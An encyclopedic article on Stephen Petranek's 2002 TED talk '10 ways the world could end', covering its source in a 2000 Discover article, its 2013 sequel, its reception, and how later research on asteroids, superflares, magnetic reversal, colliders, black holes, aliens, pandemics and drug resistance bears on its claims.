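# Stephen Petranek's 2002 TED talk "10 ways the world could end"

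## What did the talk say, and where did its list come from?

*10 ways the world could end* is a half-hour talk that Stephen Petranek, then editor of the American science magazine *Discover*, gave in February 2002 at the TED conference in Monterey, California. Petranek counted down ten dangers to humanity, from a loss of the will to live at number ten to an asteroid impact at number one, and offered a remedy for almost every one. The list came from an article published in *Discover* sixteen months earlier, but the talk left out intelligent machines, which the article had included. In 2013 he returned to the theme with a revised list of eight dangers.

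Petranek spent his career in magazines. According to his publisher's biography, Simon & Schuster's *Stephen Petranek*, he edited *The Washington Post*'s magazine, started *This Old House* for Time Inc. and was senior editor for science at *Life*. He later edited a newsletter about new technologies and wrote *How We'll Live on Mars* (2015).

TED (for Technology, Entertainment and Design) was still a private gathering in 2002. *The TED Conference* (Brown, 2002), a *New York Times* report, described a $4,000 ticket, 70 speakers and performers, and about 950 guests. The founder, Richard Saul Wurman, was presiding for the last time because he had sold the event to a foundation run by the publisher Chris Anderson. The attacks of September 11 were five months old and the dot-com crash was at its bottom. *A vision for TED* (swissmiss, 2008), a blog post about the speech Anderson gave that week, says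 that many people in the room had lost 90 per cent or more of their wealth. Brown found the attendees more introspective than in the boom years.

Petranek opened and closed his talk with the September 11 attacks. He told the audience that after the attacks he had assumed nobody would want to hear about the end of the world. Then a neuroscientist remarked that many of the problems on his list had solutions, and he went looking for them. He played a clip of President Bush promising to pay whatever security cost, agreed with it, and added that terrorists were not the only threat. In the last minute of the talk he said, "We don't want to get caught flat-footed again."

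### The countdown

Petranek counted down from ten, starting with the loss of the will to survive. He argued that depression was spreading even as people lived longer, and he wanted insurance to cover mental illness and the federal government to help pay for better drugs. Number nine was an alien invasion, for which he proposed a plan for negotiating with a more advanced species and a push into space. Number eight was the collapse of ecosystems. He called for better computer models, large reserves, no-fishing zones and a twenty-year halt to logging in the Amazon. Number seven was an accident at a particle accelerator, which smashes subatomic particles together, and he asked for watchdogs from outside physics. Number six was a biotechnology disaster, and he wanted regulators to watch that industry as closely as they watch nuclear power plants.

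Number five was a geomagnetic reversal, in which Earth's north and south magnetic poles swap and the planet's protective field weakens. Petranek's remedy was to learn to replenish the ozone layer. Number four was giant solar flares, and his response was to make Mars habitable. Number three was a new global epidemic. He would outlaw the routine feeding of antibiotics to farm animals and strengthen public health services. Number two was a rogue black hole, a collapsed star that has left its orbit and wanders through the galaxy, and he admitted that he had no good answer to it. Number one was an asteroid hitting Earth. He proposed cataloguing everything that might hit the planet, then landing a small engine on any object headed for it to push the object slowly off course.

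The ten dangers differ greatly in scale. An existential risk could kill all of humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. A global catastrophe does severe harm worldwide, but humanity survives it. Although the talk's title refers to the end of the world, several of Petranek's examples are disasters that people lived through, such as the medieval plague, which by his own figure killed one European in four. His asteroid item treats both kinds of disaster together. He said that an object five miles wide causes mass extinctions, and that one half a mile wide causes firestorms and severe cooling. He left out the magazine article's point that humans would probably survive the smaller impact, though civilisation might not.

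### Three lists

On stage, Petranek traced the subject to writers and editors talking about the universe over beers after work. A more definite source is Corey S. Powell's *20 Ways the World Could End* (2000), written for *Discover*'s October issue with research by Diane Martindale. Powell opened with the cosmologist Brandon Carter's "Doomsday argument": if humans were going to number in the trillions, it would be very odd to find oneself among the earliest of them, so perhaps there will never be trillions. He sorted the twenty scenarios into natural disasters (items 1 to 8), disasters that humans trigger (9 to 14), wilful self-destruction (15 to 17) and the work of some greater force (18 to 20).

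All ten of Petranek's dangers, and some of his wording, are in this catalogue. The talk and the catalogue both use the same quotation from the physicist Gerard O'Neill about what advanced civilisations do to primitive ones, describe aliens draining the oceans for hydrogen, and refer to "sober-minded physicists". Petranek did not name Powell or the article.

| 2000 article (item number) | Place in the 2002 talk | Place in the 2013 talk |
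|---|---|---|
| 1. Asteroid impact | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Gamma-ray burst | – | – |
| 3. Collapse of the vacuum | – | – |
| 4. Rogue black holes | 2 | – |
| 5. Giant solar flares | 4 | 7 |
| 6. Reversal of Earth's magnetic field | 5 | – |
| 7. Flood-basalt volcanism | – | 4 |
| 8. Global epidemics | 3 | 8 |
| 9. Global warming | – | 3 (with ecosystem collapse) |
| 10. Ecosystem collapse | 8 | 3 (with global warming) |
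| 11. Biotech disaster | 6 | 6 (as a new life form) |
| 12. Particle accelerator mishap | 7 | – |
| 13. Nanotechnology disaster | – | – |
| 14. Environmental toxins | – | – |
| 15. Global war | – | 2 (as nuclear war) |
| 16. Robots take over | – | 5 |
| 17. Mass insanity | 10 (as loss of the will to survive) | – |
| 18. Alien invasion | 9 | – |
| 19. Divine intervention | – | – |
| 20. It was all a dream | – | – |

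Some of the omitted disasters have no defence that money could fund. These include divine intervention, the possibility that reality is a dream, and a collapse of the vacuum, in which a more stable kind of empty space spreads at nearly the speed of light and changes the laws of physics. That could explain why they were left out, but the same reasoning would have excluded the rogue black hole, which Petranek kept and called his favourite.

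The talk's list oddly leaves out war, which had been item 15 in Petranek's own magazine. Powell had pointed out there that the United States and Russia still held almost 19,000 active nuclear warheads between them. In 2013 Petranek told a TEDx audience (TEDx events are local conferences under TED's name) that eleven years earlier nuclear war "wasn't even on my radar screen", because he had not thought it a significant threat. He now ranked it second, mainly because of India and Pakistan, which by his count had more than 100 nuclear weapons each and had fought three wars since 1947.

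That sequel, "8 ways the world could suddenly end", restored nuclear war, volcanoes, global warming and robots. It dropped aliens, the black hole, the accelerator, the magnetic reversal and despair. The new list has fewer improbable scenarios, though every entry still corresponds to a heading in the 2000 article.

Petranek also left out some of Powell's caveats. Powell had written that there was persuasive evidence that the Sun does not produce superflares, eruptions far more energetic than any flare astronomers have observed on it. He had also quoted a NASA scientist, Sten Odenwald, who said that past magnetic reversals had left no identifiable effects in the fossil record. Petranek mentioned neither point in 2002, though he did say that a direct hit by a black hole was unlikely and that most physicists thought existing accelerators were too weak to be dangerous.

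### A billion dollars for each danger

Powell had offered a list with almost no advice, and Petranek turned it into a request for money. He argued that people were in the same denial about these calamities as they had been about terrorism before September 11, and that they could not plead ignorance because science could now foresee many of them. He proposed taking 10 billion dollars from a federal budget of 2.13 trillion and giving a billion to each problem. The vast majority "could be solved" that way, he said, and people could deal with the rest.

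He described the 10 billion as "two one hundredths" of the budget, which would have been 42.6 billion. The correct share was about 0.47 per cent (10 divided by 2,130), so his mistake made the request sound more than four times as large as it was.

The figure of a billion dollars per danger is less well supported than the total, because he gave no costing for it. The only programme cost he quoted was 3 million dollars a year for NASA's asteroid search, and at that rate a billion would last 333 years. He estimated that making Mars habitable would take at least 300 years. A billion dollars spread over 300 years is 3.3 million a year, about what NASA was spending on the asteroid search. If one American in five suffered from depression, the rate he quoted for the world, a billion dollars would have covered less than two of the ten-dollar co-payments he had in mind for each patient. Some of his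 remedies, such as a ban on farm antibiotics, depend more on legislation than on funding.

Denial fairly describes how people treated the asteroid risk in 2002. Petranek showed a chart that Clark Chapman of the Southwest Research Institute had presented to Congress, which put a person's chance of dying in an impact at about one in 20,000, the same as in a passenger aircraft crash. Governments and airlines spent heavily on preventing crashes and almost nothing on the asteroid risk. It is hard to see what anyone was denying about the rogue black hole, since no spending could have protected even a public that took the danger seriously.

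### Leaving Earth as a remedy

Petranek's answer to aliens, solar flares and a black hole was to settle other worlds. He argued that neither Earth nor the Sun will last forever, so a species that wants to survive forever must colonise the Milky Way.

Mars, the only destination he described in any detail, does little against these three. It circles the same Sun. Settlers there would gain something from the greater distance, and they might be lucky enough to be on the far side when an eruption came, but a lasting fall in the Sun's output, which Petranek raised under the same heading, would chill both planets. A black hole passing through the solar system would distort the orbits of all the planets, as Powell had written, and astronomers would have a few decades' warning at most. Nobody could begin a 300-year project then. As for aliens able to cross interstellar space and carry off an ocean,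 they could presumably reach the next planet along. (Petranek's other thought, that a spacefaring humanity would meet them on better terms, is at least a reason to develop the technology, but it assumes that a civilisation with two centuries of industry behind it can close the gap in time.)

A settlement on Mars makes most sense against dangers confined to Earth, such as an impact or a collapsing ecosystem, but for those Petranek recommended quicker and cheaper measures. In 2013 he moved the idea to the entry on volcanoes, where it fits better, and argued more broadly that humanity would eventually die out unless it colonised planets "in other solar systems". Such colonies would protect humanity against the black hole if they could live without Earth, but he didn't explain how people would reach them. In Big Think's *Stephen Petranek*, a profile from the time of his book, he still calls life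 on Mars an essential back-up plan for humanity.

### Reception

The audience laughed a lot and applauded the call for mental health insurance, the logging ban and the criticism of farm antibiotics. David Weinberger (2002), a writer who posted daily reports from the conference on the web, listed all ten threats and wrote that Petranek "wasn't kidding about any of these."

In "We're All Gonna Die!" (*Wired*, July 2003), the journalist Gregg Easterbrook raised a serious objection to this kind of list, though he did not name Petranek. He argued that people fail to separate real and imminent threats from remote ones. According to *The End Is Here!*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of the piece, he reasoned that no plague, including the Black Death, has ever come close to wiping out humanity. Germs that escaped from Soviet laboratories killed 3 people in 1971 and 68 in 1979, but started no epidemic.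 He dismissed accelerator accidents and wandering black holes. He also cited September 11, but drew the opposite lesson from it, that exotic fears had drawn attention away from a mundane danger. While the White House worried about an engineered supergerm out of a thriller, real terrorists were preparing an attack with ordinary airliners.

Easterbrook made exceptions, however, for supervolcanoes and large asteroids, and the asteroid case shows that the general complaint leaves out expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold, whom the summary quotes, accepted the comparison between dying in an impact and dying on a commercial flight, but added that with an asteroid the entire human race is on the plane. An event with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing six billion people has an expected toll of 6,000 deaths a year,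 although in almost every year it kills nobody. Counting the generations that extinction would prevent makes the figure much larger.

So rarity alone is no reason to ignore a danger. But this reply works only if someone can estimate the danger's probability and money can reduce it. Asteroids meet both conditions. Nobody can estimate the probability of an alien invasion or deflect a black hole, so Easterbrook's objection still applies to much of Petranek's list and to giving every item the same billion.

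Most of the talk's audience saw it years later, after TED published the 29-minute, 42-second video in September 2007. By that November, nickyskye (2007), a member of the discussion site MetaFilter, had listed it among other TED videos worth watching. A transcript site last updated in January 2020 shows 1,928,845 views. TED had counted 2,003,218 by April 2024, so the talk had gained only about 74,000 views in at least four years.

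Petranek ruefully told the TEDx audience in 2013 that the talk had spread in the wrong places, on thousands of "nutty websites". Three weeks afterwards, he said, he was teaching his mother to use Google when a search for his name turned up 418 pages linking him to little green men from Mars. TED did not publish the video until more than five years after the conference, so either written reports like Weinberger's had prompted those pages or he was counting from the video's release. He rang Anderson, who thought it was funny and invited him back. Petranek then gave a talk on ten reasons to be optimistic about the future, which he considered the best he ever gave. Nobody posted it, and years later the TEDx organisers asked him to speak about the end of the world again.

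## How do its six dangers from space and physics look now?

Six of Petranek's ten dangers involve astronomy or physics: an asteroid impact, solar flares, a magnetic reversal, an accelerator accident, a rogue black hole and an alien invasion. The asteroid impact is the only one that anyone has practised preventing. Later research has made most of the others look less likely or less deadly than the talk described, though superflares are a partial exception.

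### Asteroids

Clark Chapman put the lifetime risk of being killed by an asteroid at one in 20,000, the same as for an air crash. The figure is an average over a very long time, so it can be this high even though hardly anyone can name a person killed by an asteroid. Suppose that an impact large enough to kill a quarter of humanity happens once every 500,000 years. Someone who lives for 75 years would have a 75 in 500,000 chance of being alive when one hits, and then a one in four chance of dying in it. The combined risk is about 1 in 27,000 (75/500,000 × 1/4), and slightly more frequent impacts would raise it to Chapman's figure.

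The sum counts every large asteroid as a possible killer. Once astronomers have found one and calculated that it will miss Earth for the next century, they can take it off the list. If they have cleared 95 per cent of the large objects, only the remaining 5 per cent still count, and the risk drops to about 1 in 530,000. Plait (2008), in *Ten Ways the World Will End*, put the lifetime odds at 1 in 700,000. The asteroids were as dangerous as ever, but people knew where more of them were going. (Comets from the outer solar system are still hard to rule out, as Petranek said.)

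Petranek expected NASA's search, which cost 3 million dollars a year, to catalogue about 80 per cent of the asteroids in ten years. NASA announced in 2011 that it had found more than 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Its budget request for 2025 included about 277 million dollars for planetary defence, over ninety times the 2002 figure. Astronomers knew of fewer than 2,000 near-Earth asteroids when Petranek spoke, and the count passed 40,000 in November 2025. He worried more about the 700,000 asteroids at least half a mile wide between Mars and Jupiter, but nearly all of those stay there, and only about a thousand near-Earth asteroids are a kilometre or more across.

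The asteroids still to be found are now mostly the smaller ones. Surveys have found fewer than half of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres. In *30 Ways the World Could End*, his 2010 update of the *Discover* list, Powell wrote that 50-metre asteroids, big enough to flatten a city, strike every few hundred years and that almost all of them were uncharted. NASA is building an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find dark asteroids that ordinary telescopes miss. The agency had been aiming to launch it in 2027, and in October 2026 NASA (2026) reported that the spacecraft's sunshade was ready.

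Asteroid 2024 YR4 was the warning system's first real test. A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered it in late 2024, and on 27 January 2025 its chance of hitting Earth in 2032 passed 1 per cent. Two days later, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026), the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the UN's space office its first formal warning. The estimate rose to 3.1 per cent, as The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4* recounts, before new observations ruled out an impact with Earth. Estimates often rise and then fall sharply like this. Early observations leave a wide band of possible positions, and as more observations narrow the band, Earth fills a larger share of it until the band no longer includes Earth.

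Asteroid 2024 YR4 kept a 4.3 per cent chance of hitting the Moon for another year. In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope observed it when no other telescope could, which extended the record of its orbit by eight months (de Wit, Burdanov and colleagues, 2026, *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*). NASA (2026) now expects it to miss the Moon by 21,200 kilometres. The asteroid is about 61 metres across (Farnocchia, 2026, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*), or 200 feet, the size Petranek gave for the object that exploded over Siberia in 1908. If an asteroid on the same path were only 10 metres across, Webb could have ruled out an Earth impact before losing sight of it, but telescopes on the ground could not (AAS Nova, 2026, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show*).

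Deflection has also now been tested. On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed its 580-kilogram DART spacecraft, at 6.1 kilometres a second, into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid 151 metres wide that circles a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success. The spacecraft's push alone would have changed the asteroid's speed by about 0.8 millimetres a second, but the impact also threw rock backwards, and the recoil raised the change to about 2.7 millimetres a second.

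The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft has arrived to inspect the damage. Astronomy Now's *NASA's spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA's Hera reveals* (2026) describes a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos itself. Dimorphos used to keep one face towards its companion but now tumbles, and hundreds of boulders, some as big as washing machines, are moving around the pair. Hera should help explain why the deflection was larger than models had predicted, which engineers need to know before they rely on the method. Greenwood reports in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (2026) that Hera will move closer in December and release two small satellites in January 2027.

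DART's success doesn't mean Earth has a defence against the asteroids that made Petranek put this danger first. When an asteroid orbiting the Sun is pushed, its displacement along its path grows to roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time elapsed. A change of 2.7 millimetres a second would take about 25 years to move a Dimorphos-sized object by one Earth radius. An asteroid half a mile wide has some 150 times the mass, so the same deflection would take about 150 DARTs or one far heavier spacecraft.

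Petranek's suggestion of putting a small ion engine on the asteroid's surface is more practical than it sounds. DART carried an ion engine with a maximum thrust about equal to the weight of an AA battery. If it pushed steadily on Dimorphos, that engine would match the effect of DART's crash in about 19 months. But asteroids spin, and 2024 YR4 turns once every 19.5 minutes by Farnocchia's measurement, so an engine on it would have to sit at one of its poles or fire for only part of each turn.

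He was wrong to say that a nuclear bomb would be little use against an asteroid because space has no air and so "you don't have anything to push against". There would be no blast wave, but X-rays from a nearby nuclear explosion would vaporise a thin layer of the asteroid's surface, and the escaping vapour would push the asteroid the other way. His ion engine works on the same principle and needs no air either. Because vaporising a thin layer is enough, he was also wrong to object that the whole asteroid would have to be melted. Nathan Moore and colleagues tested the effect at Sandia National Laboratories in *Simulation of asteroid deflection with a megajoule-class X-ray pulse* (2024). They fired intense X-rays at pieces of silica about 12 millimetres wide, which flew off at about 70 metres a second, and calculated that the method could deflect asteroids around 4 kilometres across.

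### Solar flares and superflares

Petranek's fourth danger combines several kinds of solar event. A flare is a burst of light and X-rays that reaches Earth in eight minutes and can disrupt radio. A coronal mass ejection is a cloud of magnetised gas that weighs billions of tonnes and usually takes one to three days to arrive. These clouds cause most solar disruption to power grids, and one blacked out Quebec for nine hours in March 1989. Powell had treated flares and ejections as the same thing in 2000, and Petranek followed him.

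The alarming part of the item was Petranek's claim that stars like the Sun had brightened by a factor of up to 20, in "superflares" millions of times more powerful than any solar flare. Bradley Schaefer of Yale had drawn those figures from old astronomical records. NASA's Kepler telescope later supplied much better evidence by watching one set of stars continuously for four years.

Valeriy Vasilyev and colleagues used it in *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century* (*Science*, 2024). They examined 56,450 stars with about the Sun's temperature and brightness and found 2,889 superflares on 2,527 of them. The observations of all the stars added up to some 220,000 years, or one superflare for every 76 years of observation. Flares above 10^34 ergs, tens of times the energy of the largest recorded on the Sun, occurred about once a century per star. Earlier surveys had suggested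 one every few thousand years.

The study does not show that the Sun is due for a superflare. More than 95 per cent of the stars produced none during Kepler's observations, and the study could not rule out that the stars that flared differ from the Sun. Astronomers don't know how fast many of the stars rotate, and fast-spinning stars flare more. Tree rings and ice cores record extreme bursts of solar particles, but only about one every thousand years or more over the past ten millennia, though superflares may not always send particles towards Earth. Still, Powell's statement in 2010 that there was strong evidence against the Sun ever having produced a superflare now looks too confident.

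The Sun gives off nearly 4 × 10^33 ergs every second, so a flare of 10^34 ergs would add less than three seconds' worth of sunlight, too little to fry anyone. The greater danger is to satellites, the ozone layer and power grids. Plait proposes a sturdier grid, which would help within years. Petranek wanted to start a project on Mars that would take centuries.

Petranek also warned that the Sun might dim by 1 per cent and cause "one hell of an ice age". A lasting drop of that size would cool Earth by roughly 2 degrees Celsius, compared with 5 or 6 at the depth of the last ice age. The evidence for such a drop has also weakened. In *Do We Know of Any Maunder Minimum Stars?* (2004), the astronomer Jason Wright showed that most of the supposedly Sun-like stars in long quiet spells were older and more evolved than the Sun.

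### Magnetic reversal and the ozone layer

Petranek said that the magnetic poles swap every few hundred thousand years and last swapped 780,000 years ago, so the next swap was 480,000 years late. This assumes that reversals happen at regular intervals. Turbulent flow in Earth's liquid iron core causes reversals, and the gaps between them have ranged from tens of thousands of years to nearly 40 million. If reversals happen at random with an average gap of 300,000 years, about one gap in 13 will last 780,000 years or more. The chance of a reversal starting in the next century is then about 1 in 3,000, no matter how long it has been since the last one.

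He also said the magnetic field would vanish over about 100 years, after which "we're gonna fry". In most reconstructions, a reversal takes thousands of years, and a weak, irregular field remains throughout. The atmosphere would also remain, and it shields the ground from particles about as well as 10 metres of water would.

Earth's magnetic field is weakening, and has lost about 9 per cent of its strength over the past two centuries. In 2025, Chris Finlay and colleagues used data from the European Swarm satellites to report that a weak patch over the South Atlantic had grown since 2014 by nearly half the area of continental Europe. But the field is still stronger than its average over the past few million years, and it has often weakened and recovered without reversing.

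The 2000 article's caveat, that past reversals left no identifiable fossil effects, is good evidence against mass extinction but weaker evidence against a lesser disaster. As Powell added, even a catastrophe that killed a quarter of the population would barely show in fossils. The best test is the Laschamp event, about 42,000 years ago, when the field fell to perhaps a tenth of its strength or less and the poles briefly swapped. Alan Cooper and colleagues, who dated the event with ancient kauri trees from New Zealand, argued in *A global environmental crisis 42,000 years ago* (2021) that it damaged the ozone layer, changed the climate and contributed to extinctions, including that of the Neanderthals. Andrea Picin and colleagues, and separately the anthropologist John Hawks, replied that the archaeological and fossil dates don't line up with the event. The kauri trees give a good date for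 the weak field but can't establish what it did to people, and the critics have the better case on that point.

Petranek proposed using cheap rockets to top up the ozone layer. He was right that the whole layer, brought down to the ground, would be only as thick as two pennies, but across the planet that amounts to about 3 billion tonnes. Sunlight also continuously makes and destroys ozone in the stratosphere, so added ozone would not last while the cause of the depletion remained. Rockets also release soot and chlorine, and Laura Revell and colleagues found in *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (2025) that frequent launches could do measurable harm.

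A better remedy had existed since 1987, when governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that destroy ozone. The UN's 2022 assessment projected that the layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. American agencies ranked the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fifth smallest since 1992. This recovery would not prevent ozone losses during a reversal, but the layer would be less depleted when one began.

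### Particle accelerators

In February 2002 Petranek said that Brookhaven's collider on Long Island would create tiny black holes that spring, and that the physicists expected them to evaporate. Brookhaven had no such plan. Its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider smashed gold nuclei together to melt them into a soup of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons. Under the known laws of gravity, making a black hole takes about a million billion times the energy of a proton collision even at CERN's larger collider near Geneva. In 2001 theorists proposed that CERN's collider might produce black holes if space has hidden extra dimensions. Petranek may have attributed that idea to the wrong laboratory.

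His other fear was strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks. He compared them to antimatter, which destroys ordinary matter on contact. The feared kind of strangelet would instead convert ordinary matter into more of itself, until all of Earth was a lump of strange matter.

Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting Earth and the Moon for billions of years, some with more energy than any collider can produce. The main argument that colliders are safe is that if such collisions could destroy a planet, they would already have done so. Petranek partly suggested this when he asked physicists to study the particles bombarding Earth before running experiments on the ground.

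The argument has two weaknesses. First, anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light and might pass straight through Earth, while a collider's head-on collisions could leave something slow enough to stay. Second, only people on surviving planets can ask how often such disasters happen, so their own survival proves little. Ball (2005), in *Are you confident about that?*, explains this selection effect through the work of Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, who got round it by using the date Earth formed. If catastrophes were common, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed rather late. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such disasters sterilise a planet like Earth no more than once in 1.1 billion years on average. Ball wondered whether they had inferred too much from the mere fact that we exist.

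Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano largely resolved the first problem in 2008, in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast-moving black hole. Cosmic rays strike these stars too, and if the collisions made dangerous black holes, the old white dwarfs that astronomers observe would no longer exist. This also answers much of the selection problem, because humans could still exist to notice that such stars were missing. CERN's review that year added that strangelets would be even less likely to form in its collider than at Brookhaven, because hotter collisions tear such clumps apart.

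Brookhaven's machine ran from 2000 until early 2026. It produced quark soup, which turned out to flow almost without friction, and searches there found no strangelets. Physicists using CERN's collider discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 and have seen no sign of a black hole.

Petranek's request for outside watchdogs has held up better than his physics. Particle physicists wrote the main safety reviews, and *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, describes a general weakness of such reviews. When a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, the chance that the calculation contains a mistake may be much larger than that. Independent checking is an easy way to reduce the chance of a mistake.

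### The rogue black hole

Petranek said the Milky Way contains about 10 million black holes, a figure Powell had called a guesstimate. That figure was probably too low. In *Synthetic catalog of black holes in the Milky Way* (2020), Aleksandra Olejak and colleagues simulated the life and death of the galaxy's stars and estimated that it contains about 120 million solitary black holes and 9 million more with companions.

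Petranek claimed that a black hole passing within a billion miles, a little beyond Saturn's distance from the Sun, would stretch Earth's orbit so much that surface temperatures would swing between 50 below zero and 150 degrees Fahrenheit or more. The rate of such passes is the number of black holes per unit volume, multiplied by the area of the target and by the black holes' speed.

- **Density:** if there is one black hole for every thousand stars, and three stars for every thousand cubic light years near the Sun, there are about 3 × 10⁻⁶ black holes per cubic light year.
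- **Target:** a circle with a radius of a billion miles covers about 9 × 10⁻⁸ square light years.
- **Speed:** Kailash Sahu and colleagues, who reported the first isolated stellar black hole in 2022, measured it moving at about 45 kilometres a second relative to the stars around it. Rounded up to 50, that is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ light years a year.

The product is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ approaches a year. Gravity pulls the black hole and the Sun toward each other, which roughly doubles the rate to one approach every 11 million billion years, or about 800,000 times the age of the universe. The inputs are rough, but even a thousandfold error would leave the danger negligible. Plait's lifetime odds of one in a trillion are more than a hundred times higher than the lifetime odds from this estimate, but still more than a million times lower than his odds for an asteroid.

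### Aliens

Petranek cited the discovery of planets around other stars as evidence for aliens. Astronomers knew of about 80 such planets then, and NASA's count passed 6,000 in September 2025. The Roman Space Telescope, launched in August 2026, should add tens of thousands, according to CBS News' *Roman Space Telescope, NASA's next "great observatory," poised for Sunday launch* (2026). Petranek guessed that the Milky Way held millions of planets, and astronomers now think it has at least 100 billion. He also expected NASA to send a group of planet-hunting telescopes out near Jupiter's orbit within a few years, but it never did.

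The number of planets is much weaker evidence for alien invaders than Petranek assumed. Nobody knows how often life begins on a suitable planet or how often it becomes intelligent, and either step could be so rare that a hundred billion planets are not enough. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord worked through that uncertainty in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) and found a substantial chance that humans are alone in the observable universe. The motive he gave the aliens, taking hydrogen from Earth's oceans, is also weak, because hydrogen is the most common element in the universe and Jupiter, which is mostly hydrogen, has vastly more of it than the oceans do.

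He asked how much it could cost to have a plan for negotiating with a more advanced species. Part of one had existed since 1989, when the International Academy of Astronautics adopted principles for scientists who detect a signal. It revised them in 2010. Under the principles, scientists should verify the signal, share the data openly, and send no reply before international consultation. The principles are not binding, and they cover radio messages from far away but not what to say to visitors who have already arrived.

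## How do its four dangers from disease, biotechnology, ecosystems and despair look now?

The remaining four dangers are a global epidemic, a biotechnology disaster, the collapse of ecosystems and the loss of the will to survive. People knew far more about these in 2002 than about black holes or aliens, but Petranek got many of the figures wrong, usually by exaggerating. A pandemic has since killed more than 20 million people. Deliberately engineered disease, which the talk didn't mention, is the danger in this group most likely to threaten humanity as a whole.

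### A global epidemic

Petranek's worst case was staph, a common bacterium that lives harmlessly on many people's skin. He feared that it would mutate into something virulent, contagious and untreatable, and said that only one antibiotic still worked against it. He probably meant vancomycin, the usual last resort, although American regulators had approved another drug, linezolid, in 2000. In June 2002, four months after the talk, doctors in Michigan found the first staph infection fully resistant to vancomycin. The germ had picked up the gene from another species of bacterium, which is a common way for resistance to spread. (Petranek thought staph borrowed genes from human muscle cells.)

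That strain caused no epidemic, and doctors have seen very few like it in the United States since. A drug-resistance gene helps a germ survive treatment, but it doesn't help it spread from person to person. The pandemic came from a virus instead, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. COVID-19 spread because almost nobody was immune and infected people could pass it on through the air before they felt ill.

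Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2023. The World Health Organization estimates the full toll at 22.1 million in *World Health Statistics 2026*. That figure is excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier trends predicted, so it includes people who died undiagnosed or because hospitals could not treat them. In 2021, the worst year, 17.9 per cent more people died than expected. Even so, the four-year toll was about 0.3 per cent of the world's population.

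Petranek said that the 1918 flu killed 20 million people in the United States, when the population was about 100 million. CDC's *1918 Pandemic Influenza Historic Timeline* gives about 675,000 deaths in the United States and at least 50 million worldwide. That is about one American in 150, while Petranek's figures imply one in five. Powell had written that the flu killed at least 20 million people, without limiting the number to one country, so Petranek had probably turned a low worldwide estimate into an American one. COVID-19's American death toll passed that of the 1918 flu in September 2021, according to Good Morning America's *Coronavirus death toll in US eclipses 1918 influenza pandemic estimates*, but in a population more than three times as large. Worldwide, the 1918 flu killed nearly 3 per cent of humanity, about ten times the share that COVID-19 did.

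His evidence that disease can wipe out whole species was also weak. He said a virulent disease was thought to have caused the mammal extinctions in the Americas about 12,000 years ago. Powell had credited that idea to one researcher, Ross MacPhee, and most specialists now blame human hunting, a changing climate or both. Petranek was right to worry about Ebola, which he said was reappearing too often. An epidemic in West Africa infected more than 28,000 people between 2014 and 2016, and in October 2026 the Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026) reported more than 10,000 cases in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

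### Drug resistance and the two remedies

Antimicrobial resistance, the ability of germs to survive the drugs meant to kill them, has done great harm, but not in the sudden sweep that Petranek described. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 1.14 million fewer people would have died in 2021 if drugs had worked on every resistant infection, and 4.71 million fewer if nobody had caught those infections. The larger figure includes the smaller. At the lower rate, resistance would take about 19 years to kill as many people as COVID-19 did in four.

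Staph was a good choice of germ, because global deaths attributable to MRSA, its best-known resistant form, rose from 57,200 in 1990 to 130,000 in 2021, the largest increase for any germ in the study. But CDC's *Antimicrobial Resistance Threats Report* now ranks MRSA as a "serious" threat, one level below the four it calls "urgent". Drug-resistant germs kill more than 39,000 Americans a year, according to IDSA Reporter's *CDC estimates 9.7 million infections annually from AMR threats* (2026). The global estimates may be too low, because they rely on models where records are poor. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* reports on a study that followed 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries and found that resistance accounted for a far greater share of deaths from severe hospital infections than the models had estimated.

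Petranek wanted to outlaw the routine feeding of antibiotics to farm animals because constant exposure helps bacteria become resistant. The European Union banned antibiotics as growth promoters in 2006 and banned all routine use in 2022. Since 2017, the United States has barred farmers from using medically important antibiotics to speed growth and required a vet's approval to put them in feed or water, but it still allows their use to prevent disease. American sales of these drugs for livestock fell by about 43 per cent between 2015 and 2017, then stayed near 6 million kilograms a year through 2023.

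A complete ban would probably have saved fewer lives than he hoped. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if people took 10 per cent fewer antibiotics, resistance would cause about 38,000 fewer deaths a year, roughly 3 per cent of the toll. Farm use affects human infections less directly than human use does. Naghavi and colleagues found that other measures could prevent far more deaths. Better treatment of severe infections and wider access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million between 2025 and 2050, and new drugs against one major class of resistant bacteria could prevent 11.1 million. Governments have been slow to act. *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that only 42 of 183 countries fund, carry out and monitor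 a national plan.

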